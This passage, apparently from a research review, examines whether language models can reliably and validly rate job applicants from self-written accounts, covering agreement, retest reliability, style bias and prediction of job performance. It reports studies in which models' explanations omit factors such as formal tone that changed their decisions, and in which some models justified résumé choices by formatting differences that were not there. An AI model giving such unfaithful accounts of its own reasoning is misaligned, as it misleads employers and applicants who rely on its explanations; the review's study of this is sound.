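Bunching also inflates the percentage of answers on which models agree. Two models that assigned ratings at random in the proportions above would agree on about 62 percent of answers. Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement that corrects for chance, was 0.52 across the nine models, below the 0.667 that researchers conventionally want before drawing even tentative conclusions. Models from the same company did not always agree more than models from different companies. The rankings that GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4-pro gave the ten answers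 correlated at only 0.25 in one setting, while those of Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro correlated at 0.87. These correlations are imprecise because they are based on only ten answers.

Retest reliability, or agreement between repeated ratings by the same model, ranged from an intraclass correlation of 0.16 to 0.85, and three of the nine models reached 0.75. This statistic compares the differences between answers with the differences between runs, so a low value can mean that a model's ratings change from run to run or that it rates most answers alike. GPT-5.4-mini often repeated its ratings exactly but scored 0.34 because it gave nearly every answer the same rating. Gemini 3 Flash gave identical ratings on every run for only about a fifth of the answers but scored 0.73 because it used more of the scale. An employer would want to know both how much a model's ratings vary between runs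 and how much they vary between applicants.

High retest reliability doesn't rule out bias. In Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), *Reliability without Validity*, 21 models chose the better of two chatbot answers, with each pair shown in both orders. Qwen 3 8B had a retest reliability of 0.992, but it chose the answer in one position about 69 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for an unbiased judge. Gemini 2.5 Flash had a reliability of 0.988 and a smaller position bias. A model that rates one applicant at a time can't have this bias, but it could favor polished prose just as reliably. Each suspected bias needs its own test, and some turn out to be small. In this study, the models had almost no preference for longer answers.

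Norman and colleagues also warn that raw agreement with people exaggerates how well models judge. Gemini 3.1 Pro matched the human choice in 85 percent of comparisons on one benchmark, but its chance-corrected agreement was only 0.51. Chance agreement, to which they attribute the gap, can't explain all of it. If chance agreement were one-third, as they assume, the corrected figure would be about 0.77. The raw percentage leaves out comparisons that people called ties, which probably accounts for much of the remaining gap.

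### What averaging can and can't remove

Averaging repeated ratings reduces errors that differ from run to run. Take the earlier example of a score with a weight of 0.5 on performance and 0.7 on fluency, and suppose that the remaining 26 percent of its variance is random error. Averaging enough runs removes the error and leaves 74 percent of the original variance. The correlation with performance then rises from 0.5 to

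0.5 / √0.74 ≈ 0.58

The correlation with fluency rises as well, from 0.7 to 0.81. The average is a better measure of performance than a single rating, but fluency still explains about twice as much of its variance as performance does. Arnaudo and colleagues found something similar with cover letters. When they averaged several scorings made with slightly different prompts, the features' average correlation with the intended attributes rose from 0.73 to 0.79, but leakage from other attributes also rose, from 0.109 to 0.118.

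Sunkavalli's analysis shows that repeating the scoring may remove little of the variation in scores. The 12 models each scored 977 Brazilian student essays three times. Differences between runs accounted for only 8 percent of the variance. Another 17 percent came from some models being stricter than others, and 14 percent from particular models scoring particular essays unusually high or low. Averaging across models reduces these two parts as well. The largest part, 57 percent, came from some essays scoring higher than others across the models. That part includes real differences in quality and any preference that all the models share, and the analysis can't separate them.

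Differences in strictness matter most when an employer sets a pass mark. The average scores of the strictest and most lenient models differed by 219 points on a 1,000-point scale, although every model's correlation with human scores was between 0.47 and 0.56. Replacing Claude Sonnet 4.5 with Sonnet 4.6 lowered scores by 133 points. An employer who switched models during a hiring round could reject later applicants for answers that would have passed earlier.

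A panel of different models helps only to the extent that their errors differ. If *k* models are equally accurate and each pair's errors correlate at *r*, the panel is worth this many independent models:

*k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), nine models had an average error correlation of 0.39, making them equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges. With the same correlation, even an unlimited number of models would be equivalent to fewer than 2.6. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, while independent errors would have produced less than one such case. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that ten models were equivalent to about 3.5 independent judges, and that using different model families, prompt styles or training seeds did not eliminate the shared errors.

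Neither panel rated people, so the numbers may not apply to ratings based on self-written accounts. Panels can still be worthwhile because averaging across models has improved ratings in some personality studies. However, averaging can't correct a bias toward certain writing styles if all the models share it.

### Why a model's reasons don't settle the matter

A model that rates an applicant 4 out of 5 can also explain the rating, perhaps by citing the private conversation and the checklist. The explanation can't have influenced the number if the model wrote it afterward. If the explanation comes first, the model generates the rating from text that includes it, so it may well affect the rating. Even then, parts of the account that the explanation doesn't mention can also affect the rating.

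In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) tested seven models for such omissions in hiring, loan and university admissions decisions. They edited applications to create pairs that differed in one respect, then looked for edits that changed decisions but that the models seldom cited as a reason. In the loan task, a formal tone raised the approval rates of two Gemma models by 3 to 4 percentage points, but the models usually did not give tone as a reason. The test did not flag tone as a hidden influence in hiring or admissions. The applications were résumés and profiles rather than self-accounts, and some edits may have changed more than intended. Still, the result shows that a model's explanations are not a dependable way to check whether style affected its decisions.

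Explanations that resemble a human rater's are not much better evidence. Hua, Jiao and Song (2025), in *Comparison of Scoring Rationales Between Large Language Models and Human Raters*, compared seven older models' explanations with those of one human rater for 30 emails by students of Chinese. For six of the seven models, the explanations were slightly more similar when the scores differed by one point than when they matched, although the paper concludes the opposite. One of those six comparisons rests on a single email, and the whole sample is small. At least in this study, a model could give reasons much like the human rater's and still give a different score.

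## How closely ratings match other measures of the same trait

Researchers usually compare a model's ratings of a trait with the same people's self-ratings on a questionnaire. Because the two methods are very different, agreement between them is the kind of convergent evidence that Campbell and Fiske wanted. Recent studies have mostly made this comparison for personality and symptoms of mental disorder rather than for skills such as teamwork. The correlations range from about zero to above 0.7, depending on the text, the trait and whether researchers trained the model on scored examples.

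### Diaries and streams of thought

*Assessing personality using zero-shot generative AI scoring of brief open-ended text* (Wright, Ringwald and colleagues, 2026) reports some of the better results for zero-shot ratings. Seven commercial models rated people on the Big Five, the traits psychologists most often use to describe personality: extraversion, agreeableness, conscientiousness, openness and neuroticism (or its opposite, emotional stability). Some participants had recorded short daily video diaries, and others had talked at greater length about whatever was on their minds. The models' ratings agreed with self-reports about as well as, or better than, established benchmarks such as ratings by other people, repeated self-reports in daily life, and machine-learning models built for the purpose. The average of the seven models' ratings agreed with self-reports best.

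According to *Say what's on your mind, and AI can tell*, a University of Michigan news release about the study, there were more than 160 participants, and the models' ratings often matched people's self-ratings better than ratings by friends or family do. The release adds that the study did not make this comparison directly. The figures for friends and family therefore come from research on other people, who may have filled in different questionnaires, so a small advantage for the models would not mean much.

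Ringwald, Taxali and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable, context-sensitive psychiatric assessment with large language models and brief diaries*, then looked for signs of mental disorder in the same set of diaries. The 108 participants had recorded themselves for about a minute each day, describing the day's most significant event and how they behaved and felt. Software transcribed the recordings, which averaged 120 words. Six models scored every transcript from 0 to 100 on five domains: negative affectivity (a tendency toward distress), detachment from other people, disinhibition (acting on impulse), antagonism and anankastia (rigid over-control). The researchers averaged the models' scores. At the end of each day, participants also rated themselves on 81 statements such as "I acted aggressively toward someone."

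In the study, people whom the models generally rated higher also tended to score higher on the daily questionnaire. This correlation averaged 0.42 across the five domains and ranged from 0.32 to 0.61. The models' ratings also tended to reflect when someone was having a worse day than usual, but this correlation was lower, averaging 0.28. Both correlations were highest for negative affectivity.

The correlation of 0.42 describes people's average levels over about 15 diaries each, or some 1,800 words, and the statistical analysis also allows for chance variation from day to day. It therefore doesn't show how much a model can learn from 120 words. It is also not very precise, since a single correlation of 0.42 in a sample of 108 has a 95 percent confidence interval from about 0.25 to 0.56.

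The daily questionnaire also covered the same days as the diaries. When Ringwald and colleagues instead used a questionnaire from the start of the study, the average correlation fell to 0.28. In several cases, a model's rating of one domain correlated most strongly with a different domain on that questionnaire. The participants' own daily self-ratings had the same problem, so the models can't be the only cause.

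### Where the diaries were silent

Trainee clinical psychologists had interviewed the participants at the start of the study, which gave the researchers a measure that didn't rely on questionnaires. The models' ratings correlated with the interview ratings of the same trait at 0.54 for negative affectivity, 0.32 for disinhibition and 0.28 for detachment. The correlations for antagonism and anankastia were below 0.15 and not statistically significant.

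Daily self-reports of antagonism and anankastia did not match the interviews either. Ringwald and colleagues conclude that the mismatch is a general problem of method rather than a specific failing of the models. That conclusion is reasonable, but the shared mismatch is no evidence that the models' antagonism and anankastia scores measure what clinicians mean by those terms.

The antagonism ratings also depend on what people choose to mention. On other measures, people the models rated as antagonistic seemed more agreeable and less narcissistic than people who rated themselves as antagonistic. The researchers suggest that people don't mention their worst behavior when they talk about their day, although they will admit to it on a questionnaire. An applicant describing a conflict at work has even more reason not to mention it.

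Some of the ratings may also reflect general distress. Disinhibition ratings correlated more strongly with negative affectivity in the interviews (0.50) than with disinhibition (0.32). Antagonism ratings correlated at 0.36 with interviewed negative affectivity, though they did not match interviewed antagonism. Ringwald and colleagues argue that the ratings must reflect more than distress, because each correlated most strongly with its own domain on the daily questionnaire. Both findings can hold, since a rating can reflect something specific to its domain as well as a good deal of general distress.

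### A worked multitrait-multimethod table

Sylvara and colleagues published all the correlations needed to check for this kind of overlap in a setting closer to hiring. Their chatbot asked 15 interview questions, three for each Big Five trait, and participants typed answers averaging 48 words. Meta's Llama 3.1 rated the answers zero-shot on a scale that described the behavior expected at each level. The table covers three of the five traits for the 88 working adults in the study. "Self" means a questionnaire about personality at work, and "model" means Llama's ratings.

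| | Self: extraversion | Self: agreeableness | Self: conscientiousness | Model: extraversion | Model: agreeableness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self: agreeableness | 0.44 | | | | |
| Self: conscientiousness | 0.43 | 0.82 | | | |
| Model: extraversion | **0.30** | 0.22 | 0.09 | | |
| Model: agreeableness | 0.34 | **0.40** | 0.30 | 0.58 | |
| Model: conscientiousness | 0.09 | 0.16 | **0.12** | 0.55 | 0.64 |

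The bold numbers are the convergent correlations, which should be clearly above zero. The correlations for extraversion and agreeableness are, but the 0.12 for conscientiousness is not, because in a sample of 88 a correlation must reach about 0.21 to be statistically significant.

Each bold number should also be higher than the other correlations between the questionnaire and the model in its row and column. Agreeableness passes again. Conscientiousness fails badly, because self-rated conscientiousness correlated more strongly with the model's agreeableness rating (0.30) than with its conscientiousness rating (0.12). Extraversion fails narrowly, because self-rated extraversion correlated at 0.34 with the model's agreeableness rating and at 0.30 with its extraversion rating, a difference that could easily be chance.

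The hardest test compares the convergent correlations, shown in bold, with correlations between different traits measured by the same method. The model's three ratings correlated with one another at 0.55 to 0.64, well above any of the convergent correlations. So the model's rating of someone's extraversion predicts its other ratings of that person better than it predicts their self-rated extraversion. This may be a halo effect, perhaps caused by how fully or fluently each person writes.

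The questionnaire fails this test too. Self-rated agreeableness and conscientiousness correlated at 0.82, so the questionnaire barely distinguished between them in this group. Perhaps people who wanted to look like good employees gave themselves high marks for both. Among the 130 students in the study, who filled in a questionnaire that didn't mention work, the correlation was 0.36.

Sylvara and colleagues also had three trained people rate the same answers. Averaged across all five traits, the model's ratings correlated with theirs at 0.73 for the working adults and 0.68 for the students, but with the self-reports at only 0.22 and 0.20. The human raters' correlations with the self-reports were about as low, at 0.17 and 0.23. This suggests that the main limit was what the answers contained rather than the model's ability to read them.

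The study's summary statistics make convergence look better than this because half of the comparisons behind them are between methods that scored the same answers. The average convergent correlation was 0.43 for the working adults and 0.40 for the students. For the working adults, this was still lower than the average correlation between different traits measured by the same method (0.56). The researchers conclude that method effects outweighed differences between traits. For the students, the convergent average was slightly higher than the same-method average (0.35).

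The researchers attribute part of the problem to the short answers. In an earlier study, 203 working adults in Switzerland answered the same 15 questions in person, averaging 166 words per answer. Human ratings of those interviews correlated with self-reports at 0.34 on average. The comparison supports the researchers' explanation, but the Swiss interviewers could also see and hear the candidates, and the candidates expected feedback on their performance.

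### Longer interviews and a picture task

Longer accounts don't always produce better ratings. In *Personality Inference From Semistructured Interviews Using Large Language Models*, Zhu, Maharjan and colleagues (2026) used transcripts from 518 people. The transcripts averaged 2,955 words, far longer than most self-accounts. GPT-5 mini's zero-shot ratings correlated with self-reports at between −0.09 and 0.16, depending on the trait. Asking the model to reason before rating made almost no difference.

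These correlations are too close to zero to be explained by the noise in a questionnaire with only ten items. Openness had the least reliable scale, with an internal consistency of 0.43, and even that would reduce a true correlation of 0.40 only to about 0.26. Zhu and colleagues suggest that the type of text matters, because their participants answered set questions while those of Wright and colleagues talked more freely. But Zhu and colleagues also used one small model, while Wright and colleagues averaged seven, so it isn't clear which difference was responsible.

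Fine-tuning produced higher correlations, as it had for Chawota and colleagues. Zhu and colleagues twice trained GPT-4.1 mini on 80 percent of the participants and tested it on the rest. In the better run for each trait, the correlations were 0.72 for conscientiousness, 0.63 for agreeableness, 0.42 for neuroticism and 0.39 for extraversion. The correlation for openness stayed slightly below zero in both runs, and the one for extraversion fell to 0.17 in the second.

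The two highest correlations may not come from reading personality, though. The participants came from five studies, of firefighters, people with multiple sclerosis, people who had been injured or traumatized, first-year students and other adults in the community. Each study asked its own questions, so the transcripts show which group each speaker belonged to. If the groups differed in average conscientiousness, a model could score well by recognizing firefighters, without detecting any differences among them. The main results pool all five groups, so they can't rule this out. Such a shortcut would be easy to learn, which would fit the study's finding that a simpler method, based on numerical representations of the text, worked at least as well when trained on 82 people as on 414. Checking the correlations within each group would help settle the question.

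Yang and Li (2026), in *From direct scoring to cue integration*, asked people about themselves only indirectly. They showed 374 people, mostly young employees attending workplace training, a picture of numbered characters. Participants, who had filled in a Big Five questionnaire the day before, said aloud which character was most like them at work, with family and with friends, and which characters they liked most and least. GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek 3.2 then rated the transcripts directly, without training. Both models' ratings correlated with the questionnaire at about 0.46 for extraversion and between 0.04 and 0.18 for the other four traits.

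Extraversion is probably easier to rate because the task had people place themselves in social scenes. They had little occasion to mention their anxieties and, at a work event, good reason not to. Yang and Li also warn that models may mistake socially desirable language for a trait. For example, someone who talks about duty and cooperation may be conscientious, or may just know how trainees are expected to sound.

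Direct ratings also put people in the wrong place on the scale. The 38 least agreeable participants averaged 2.4 out of 9 on the questionnaire, but DeepSeek gave them an average of 6.7. Most of this gap would occur with any predictor this weak. When ratings correlate at only 0.18 with the questionnaire, the best prediction for anyone is close to the sample average of 6.1, so even perfectly calibrated ratings would have averaged about 6.0 for these 38 people. Yang and Li instead attribute such errors to a tendency to pull extreme scores toward a socially acceptable middle. The models did add errors of their own, since giving everyone the average score would have been more accurate for every trait except extraversion.

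Yang and Li got better results by having the models extract specific evidence, record whether each piece concerned the speaker or an ideal, and pass the evidence to a formula trained on questionnaire scores. With DeepSeek, this raised the correlation for conscientiousness from 0.04 to 0.29. Before the training step, DeepSeek's evidence scores for conscientiousness correlated with the questionnaire at only 0.07, so most of the improvement seems to come from the training. Yang and Li decline to credit the improvement to the evidence alone.

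Ratings based on social media posts, which are not self-accounts, show similarly modest agreement. In *Inferring Personality From Social Media Activity Using Large Language Models*, two models rated 1,214 Facebook users. The models' combined ratings correlated with self-reports at 0.23 for extraversion and 0.14 for agreeableness, controlling for sex and age. Without that control, a model can reach some agreement by guessing that a writer is, say, a young woman and giving her ratings typical of young women.

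### Agreement with what people think of themselves

Zhu and colleagues describe their models as predicting self-reported trait scores rather than measuring personality. In the diary studies, Ringwald and colleagues told the models to respond as if they were the participant, and Wright and colleagues had theirs answer personality questions the way each person would. A model that follows such instructions well will reproduce the mistakes people make in describing themselves.

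Ringwald and colleagues note that their average correlation of 0.42 between model ratings and self-ratings is close to the 0.43 to 0.45 that meta-analyses have found between people's self-reports of psychological problems and reports by others who know them. But the findings of Connelly and Ones suggest that when a friend and the person disagree, the friend may be right, so a model that matches self-ratings more closely than a friend does is not necessarily better.

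For an employer, the question is what agreement with self-reports implies about conduct, and on its own it implies very little. Suppose a model's ratings correlate at 0.42 with self-reports, and self-reports correlate at 0.30 with some measure of conduct at work. If the ratings reflect conduct only through the person's self-image, the two correlations multiply to about 0.13. But they could also contain other information, and then the possible values run from

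0.42 × 0.30 − √((1 − 0.42²)(1 − 0.30²)) ≈ −0.74

to 0.99, which is the result when the square root is added instead. The extremes are unrealistic, but the range shows that a convergent correlation of this size can't stand in for a direct comparison with conduct.

Ratings by acquaintances provide a comparison that doesn't rely on self-report. In *Large language models can infer psychological dispositions of social media users*, Peters and Matz (2024) had personality ratings from Facebook friends for 68 of the users they studied. GPT-4's ratings, based on the users' posts, correlated with the friends' ratings at 0.28 on average, nearly as high as the 0.30 for the users' self-reports. So GPT-4's ratings reflected something that other people also saw in the users. With only 68 people, however, the confidence interval for a correlation of 0.28 runs from about 0.04 to 0.48. The friends may also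 have formed their impressions partly from the same posts.

Ratings by experts who read the same text are less useful for this purpose. In a 2024 study by Ganesan and colleagues, cited by Ringwald and colleagues, people wrote short descriptions of their depression. The model's ratings correlated at 0.81 with the experts' ratings but at 0.46 with the writers' own reports.

### Whether style could produce the agreement

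If conscientious people tend to write more carefully, a model could agree with their self-reports by rating only how carefully they write. General fluency can't fully explain ratings that distinguish between traits, but different traits may go with different habits of wording. Maharjan, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Psychometric Evaluation of Large Language Model Embeddings for Personality Trait Prediction*, studied Reddit posts rather than self-accounts and found that the numerical representations of text they used to predict personality were related to simple counts of word types. For agreeableness, for example, the link was strongest for pronouns, at 0.40. A model that relied on such cues could distinguish between traits and still be responding to style.

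Maharjan and colleagues treated each of the roughly 935,000 posts in the Reddit data as an independent sample, although only 1,568 people wrote them. If the same person's posts appeared in both the training and test data, the models could have done well by recognizing how particular people write.

In the picture task, Yang and Li also tried predicting personality from counts of words in 93 categories, including pronouns and emotional terms. This gave a correlation of only 0.09 for extraversion, compared with 0.46 for the language models' direct ratings. The models must have used something that these counts miss, perhaps what people said about themselves or a less easily counted aspect of style, such as how lively an answer sounded.

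The lower of the two correlations from the daily diaries, 0.28, is the best evidence against a purely stylistic explanation. The models rated the same person as more distressed on days when that person reported more distress. Dialect, schooling and general skill with words hardly change from one day to the next, so the correlation has to come from something that varies, such as the events described or the tone of that day's account. Transcription also removed any differences in spelling.

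Hiring depends on comparisons between people, though, and stable differences in how people talk could account for part of the 0.42. Cues that work for one group of speakers may also fail for another, and Ringwald and colleagues could not test whether the ratings were biased for or against any demographic group.

*LEX-EC* (2026) has a model rate students from their short written introductions, and compares ordinary prompts with one that tells the model to use only features such as writing style and word choice. If both kinds of prompt produced equal agreement with self-reports, style alone could explain that agreement. But the ordinary ratings might not have relied on style, and a model told to ignore content might still use it.

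## Whether the ratings predict performance

Employers care more about whether a rating predicts job performance than whether it matches people's opinions of themselves. Researchers test this by correlating the ratings with a measure of performance, such as supervisors' evaluations or training results. Even the best hiring methods predict performance only moderately well, so a model's ratings have to be judged against those methods rather than against perfect prediction.

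### What established methods achieve

Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2022) re-analyzed decades of this research in *Revisiting Meta-Analytic Estimates of Validity in Personnel Selection*. They estimated that structured interviews, in which every candidate answers the same job-related questions, correlate with job performance at 0.42. The estimate was 0.38 for biographical data, meaning questionnaires about a person's past that employers score according to which answers have predicted performance before. For tests of mental ability it was 0.31, down from about 0.5 in earlier reviews.

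All these figures are higher than the observed correlations because they include corrections. One correction adjusts for unreliable measures of job performance. If two supervisors' ratings of the same employees would correlate at only 0.5, researchers divide the observed correlation by √0.5, which raises 0.20 to 0.28. Another adjusts for range restriction, which occurs when employers hire the high scorers. Employers see later performance only for the people they hired, and those people's scores vary too little to show the full relationship. Sackett and colleagues concluded that earlier reviews had overcorrected for range restriction.

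Raw correlations are safer to compare when studies correct in different ways. *Can Legal and Professional Personnel Selection Principles be Met With Machine Learning* (Campion, 2025), a review of machine scoring in hiring, reports that ability tests correlate with performance at about 0.20 before correction and 0.40 after. For accomplishment records scored by people, *Initial Investigation Into Computer Scoring of Candidate Essays for Personnel Selection* (Campion, Campion and colleagues, 2016) cites a meta-analysis of 15 studies that found 0.24 before correction and 0.45 after. Both corrected figures come from research older than the 2022 re-analysis, so they may be too high.

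### Accomplishment records scored by software

The 2016 study tested whether software could replace the people who score accomplishment records. Candidates for professional jobs with a large US government employer wrote six 200-word accounts, each about an accomplishment that showed a competency such as leadership or critical thinking. Three trained raters scored every candidate on the six competencies.

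Campion and colleagues built their scorer from the files of 41,429 candidates. The software picked out common words and phrases, the researchers grouped them into categories, and a regression weighted the categories by how well they predicted the raters' scores. The scorer also used candidates' job histories, test results and other details the raters had seen. Its scores correlated with the panel's at about 0.6 for each competency, which is roughly the reliability of a single rater.

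The study had no data on job performance. The closest measure it had was applicants' results in the next stage of hiring, which consisted of a group discussion, a management case exercise and a structured interview. The computer's total scores correlated with those results at 0.25, compared with 0.13 for the raters' scores. Applicants were selected for that stage by the raters' scores, which restricted the range of scores, but this doesn't explain the gap, because the correlations were 0.30 and 0.17 after correcting for it.

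Software trained to imitate raters could predict better than they did because it gives the same weight to the same evidence every time, so it can keep what the raters had in common and drop their inconsistencies. The 0.25 doesn't reflect the accounts alone, because the computer also used test results. The later exercises also presumably favored people who express themselves well, which would help the same candidates at both stages whether or not they were better at the job.

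Campion and colleagues read the 100 leadership records that the computer had overrated most relative to the raters. Some used the vocabulary of leadership to describe poor leadership, such as being harsh with team members, and others bragged or just listed past jobs. Some of the records the computer underrated had unusual wording. In a random sample of 100 leadership records, scores correlated with a measure of reading ease at −0.25 and −0.30, so prose that was harder to read tended to score higher. The researchers suggest that good examples of leadership may need more complex writing to explain, or that complex writing may just look better.

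A current language model would probably classify bullying a team as a poor example of leadership, so its ratings should be better than these in that respect. But we still can't assume the 0.25 applies to a current model's ratings.

### Applications for officer training

Campion, Campion and colleagues had a better criterion in *Using Natural Language Processing to Increase Prediction and Reduce Subgroup Differences* (2023). They scored 1,828 applications to the US Air Force's officer training school and obtained training results for 300 successful applicants for flying jobs and 622 for other jobs. The training lasts nine to 17 weeks and includes exams, papers, leadership exercises, fitness tests and inspections of dress and dormitories. Instructors and fellow trainees also rank the trainees.

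The scoring was much cruder than a language model's. Software sorted the words in each part of the application into categories and scored that part by the number of different categories it mentioned. The statement of objectives, where applicants explained why they wanted to become officers, averaged a little over 40 categories.

Adding these text scores to ability tests increased the share of variance explained in training results by 8.5 percentage points on average. The gain was this large partly because the ability tests explained at most 4 percent. When the prediction also included college grades and the number of past jobs, the text scores added 5.3 points. Even that may be an overestimate, because the full predictions explained 10 to 16 percent of the variance in the main analysis but only 6 to 13 percent in cross-validation, which tests a formula on people whose data weren't used to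 fit it.

Applicants did not write all of the text, either. It included comments by an interviewing officer, which were among the strongest predictors. Leaving them out reduced the text's average gain over the selection board's own scores only modestly, from 8.0 to 6.7 points for flying jobs and from 5.0 to 4.3 points for other jobs.

The statement of objectives is the part of the application most like a self-written account. The number of categories it mentioned correlated at 0.17 to 0.27 with training scores, instructors' rankings and peers' rankings. Ratings by boards of three senior officers, who had read the whole application, correlated at 0.25 to 0.36 with the same measures.

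Verbal ability doesn't seem to explain the statement's predictive value. The count was almost unrelated to scores on a verbal test covering vocabulary, analogies and reading comprehension (−0.02 for flying jobs and −0.08 for others). Controlling for the length of the text also made little difference to the results. These checks are useful, but they don't rule out an effect of writing skill, because someone can do well on a vocabulary test and still write badly.

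Previous military service is a more serious rival explanation. Among applicants for flying jobs, statements by people with Air Force experience mentioned 52 categories on average, compared with 36 for people without it. For other jobs, the averages were 45 and 31. Experienced applicants probably also do better in officer training, in which case the count would predict results even if it reflected only their experience. The letters of reference fit this explanation. Letters for applicants without Air Force experience covered far more categories, and the count for letters correlated slightly negatively with training results. Comparing only applicants with the same service history would remove the advantage of experience.

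### Simulations, interviews and college essays

*Improving measurement and prediction in personnel selection* (Koenig, Tonidandel and colleagues, 2023) combines six studies of machine learning in real hiring systems. Few of them bear directly on self-accounts. The first used 7,017 answers to questions about customer service, in which applicants described either past behavior or what they would do in a hypothetical situation. It tested whether a model trained on answers to some questions could reproduce experts' ratings of answers to others, so it measured agreement with experts rather than job performance. The sixth study scored job descriptions rather than people.

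The other four are more relevant to prediction, although they mostly scored responses to exercises and simulations. According to Campion, three compared the scores with supervisors' ratings of managers and technical professionals, and the fourth predicted the performance and turnover of warehouse workers. In one of the studies, scoring open-ended answers improved slightly on the predictions of an employer's existing tests.

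*Developing and Validating Automated Scoring for an Audio Constructed Response Simulation* reports on a system built by training BERT, an early language model, on human scores of spoken answers in a job simulation. The model's scores correlated with the human scores at 0.66 to 0.74, but with supervisors' ratings of job performance at only 0.08 to 0.21. The model had learned to judge the answers much as people did, but the answers contained only a little information about how supervisors would rate the work. The scores still added 2.8 percent to the variance that existing assessments explained.

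Video interviews gave a similar result. In *Psychometric Properties of Automated Video Interview Competency Assessments*, machine scores had an average raw correlation of 0.24 with the criteria in five organizations.

Lira, Gardner and colleagues (2023), in *Using Artificial Intelligence to Assess Personal Qualities in College Admissions*, studied texts much closer to self-accounts, applicants' essays of up to 150 words about an extracurricular activity or a job. People read 3,131 of these essays and recorded whether each showed qualities such as leadership, teamwork and perseverance, and the researchers fine-tuned a language model on those judgments. In a national sample of 309,594 applicants, the model's scores together improved predictions of who would graduate from college within six years. However, even a tiny improvement is statistically detectable in a sample that large. Graduation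 also depends on money and family circumstances, which can affect what a teenager can write about.

The table compares the raw correlations from the hiring studies.

| What was scored | Scoring method | Outcome | Raw correlation | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mental ability tests | Standard test scoring | Job performance | About 0.20 | Campion |
| Accomplishment records | Human raters | Job performance | 0.24 | Meta-analysis cited by Campion and colleagues (2016) |
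| Accomplishment records and other application data | Model trained on raters' scores | Later hiring exercises | 0.25 | Campion and colleagues (2016) |
| Statements of objectives | Count of categories | Officer training results | 0.17 to 0.27 | Campion and colleagues (2023) |
| Spoken answers in a job simulation | Model trained on human scores | Supervisors' ratings | 0.08 to 0.21 | *Developing and Validating Automated Scoring for an Audio Constructed Response Simulation* |
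| Video interviews | Machine-learning model | Criteria in five organizations | 0.24 | *Psychometric Properties of Automated Video Interview Competency Assessments* |

On these figures, machine scoring predicts performance about as well as ability tests do, which is also Campion's conclusion. But a correlation of 0.24 leaves a lot of room for error about individuals. If scores and performance are both normally distributed, the higher-scoring of two randomly chosen applicants would be the better performer about 58 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent by chance. At a correlation of 0.42, the corrected estimate for structured interviews, the figure would be 64 percent.

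A scorer trained on people's ratings can learn their preference for a certain kind of writing. Campion, who co-wrote the accomplishment-record and Air Force studies, is therefore wrong to argue that machine learning is incapable of subjectivity and bias.

### Zero-shot ratings

The systems in these studies either counted categories or learned from data, and most are older than today's general-purpose language models. A model that an employer gives only a rubric has no examples of which accounts came from good employees, and in the comparison by Chawota and colleagues, zero-shot ratings agreed least with people's self-reports. But such a model can interpret a story that a count of categories would miss, and it hasn't learned the preferences of one employer's raters.

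In *A Comparative Analysis of Predictive Model and Large Language Model Approaches*, a doctoral dissertation at Auburn University, Couvillion (2025) used data from 636 employees recruited online to train models that score workplace competencies. Couvillion then tested those models on 103 employees taking part-time MBA classes in China and had large language models score the same people. The language models received four kinds of prompt, with or without scored examples and with or without instructions to reason before answering.

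The language models' scores had better convergent and discriminant evidence than the trained models' scores, and they improved the prediction of a criterion more when added to other measures. This is encouraging for employers who can't train their own scorer, but the comparison may have favored the language models. The trained models had to score people from a different population than the one they had learned from, while the language models had no such training to transfer. The sample was also only 103 people, and at that size an observed correlation of 0.30 would have a 95 percent confidence interval from about 0.11 to 0.47. The university has embargoed the dissertation until December 2030, and the public abstract doesn't name the criterion or give the size of the advantage.

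The evidence that personality ratings predict performance is weaker than the evidence that they agree with questionnaires. Campion cites several studies in which machine scores of personality correlated with self-reports, but notes that none of them examined job performance. Chawota and colleagues have since reported some criterion-related evidence for scores from open-ended answers, but found that validity depended on the method.

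### When the evidence is on the page

Models do better when the text they read is itself the work to be judged. *From Text to Insight* (Li, Zhou and Xu, 2026) compared several models with human raters on 744 pieces of written work. The best models' ratings correlated at up to 0.62 with the consensus of outside experts, compared with 0.50 for the human raters' combined ratings. Newer models showed little halo effect, while GPT-4 was much more susceptible to it.

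A reader can judge a report's quality from its text, but a 100-word story about a conflict at work doesn't show what the writer is like on other days. The 0.62 therefore applies to evaluating work and doesn't suggest that a model can predict work nearly as well from a self-account. Even for written work, the experts and the models might both give higher ratings to polished prose.

Choosing between résumés is also easier when the relevant differences are visible. In *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening*, Castleman, Shen and colleagues (2026) created pairs of résumés in which one candidate was known to be better. They took the required and preferred qualifications from a job advertisement and had a model write a résumé that met exactly the required ones. They made weaker versions by removing one, two or three required qualifications, and stronger versions by adding preferred ones.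 Nine models had to pick the better résumé or decline to choose.

Accuracy varied widely between models when the résumés differed by only one qualification. Claude Sonnet 4 chose correctly in 87 percent of the pairs written by Claude and 93 percent of those written by Gemini, while GPT-4o mini did so in 50 and 59 percent. With three differences, the best models were right at least 98 percent of the time. In most mistakes, the model declined to choose rather than picking the weaker candidate. Accuracy was 9 percentage points lower on average for real résumés from a Reddit forum, which the researchers anonymized. All nine models are now more than a year old, so current ones may do better.

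The researchers also paired résumés that listed the same qualifications in different words and carried different demographic signals. The right answer was to decline to choose between them. For software engineering jobs, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 declined in 95 to 99 percent of pairs, but Llama 3.1 8B declined in only 18 percent. Some models justified a choice by citing better formatting, although the two résumés were formatted much the same. So irrelevant differences don't have to decide the outcome, at least when a strong model has a list of qualifications to check.

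Castleman and colleagues call the first of these measures criterion validity, but their criterion was the list of qualifications, and the study did not measure anyone's job performance. Accuracy of around 90 percent shows that a model can find relevant facts in a document, whereas the 58 percent for a correlation of 0.24 concerns what people do later. The two figures are far apart partly because performance depends on many things that no application contains. Self-accounts also lack the checkable items that made the résumé task manageable. Even with résumés, models were slightly less accurate when the candidates differed in soft skills such as curiosity (81 percent) than when they differed in educational credentials (85 percent).

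### Why prediction leaves the construct open

Suppose an employer finds a correlation of 0.21 between a model's teamwork ratings and later performance. In the earlier two-ingredient example, a score that responded only to fluency had the same correlation. The employer could still use the ratings to predict performance, but the correlation would give no reason to think they measure teamwork.

A separate writing test can show how much of the prediction depends on writing. Suppose the ratings correlate at 0.24 with performance and at 0.5 with the writing test, and the writing test correlates at 0.3 with performance. The correlation between ratings and performance after removing what both share with the writing test is

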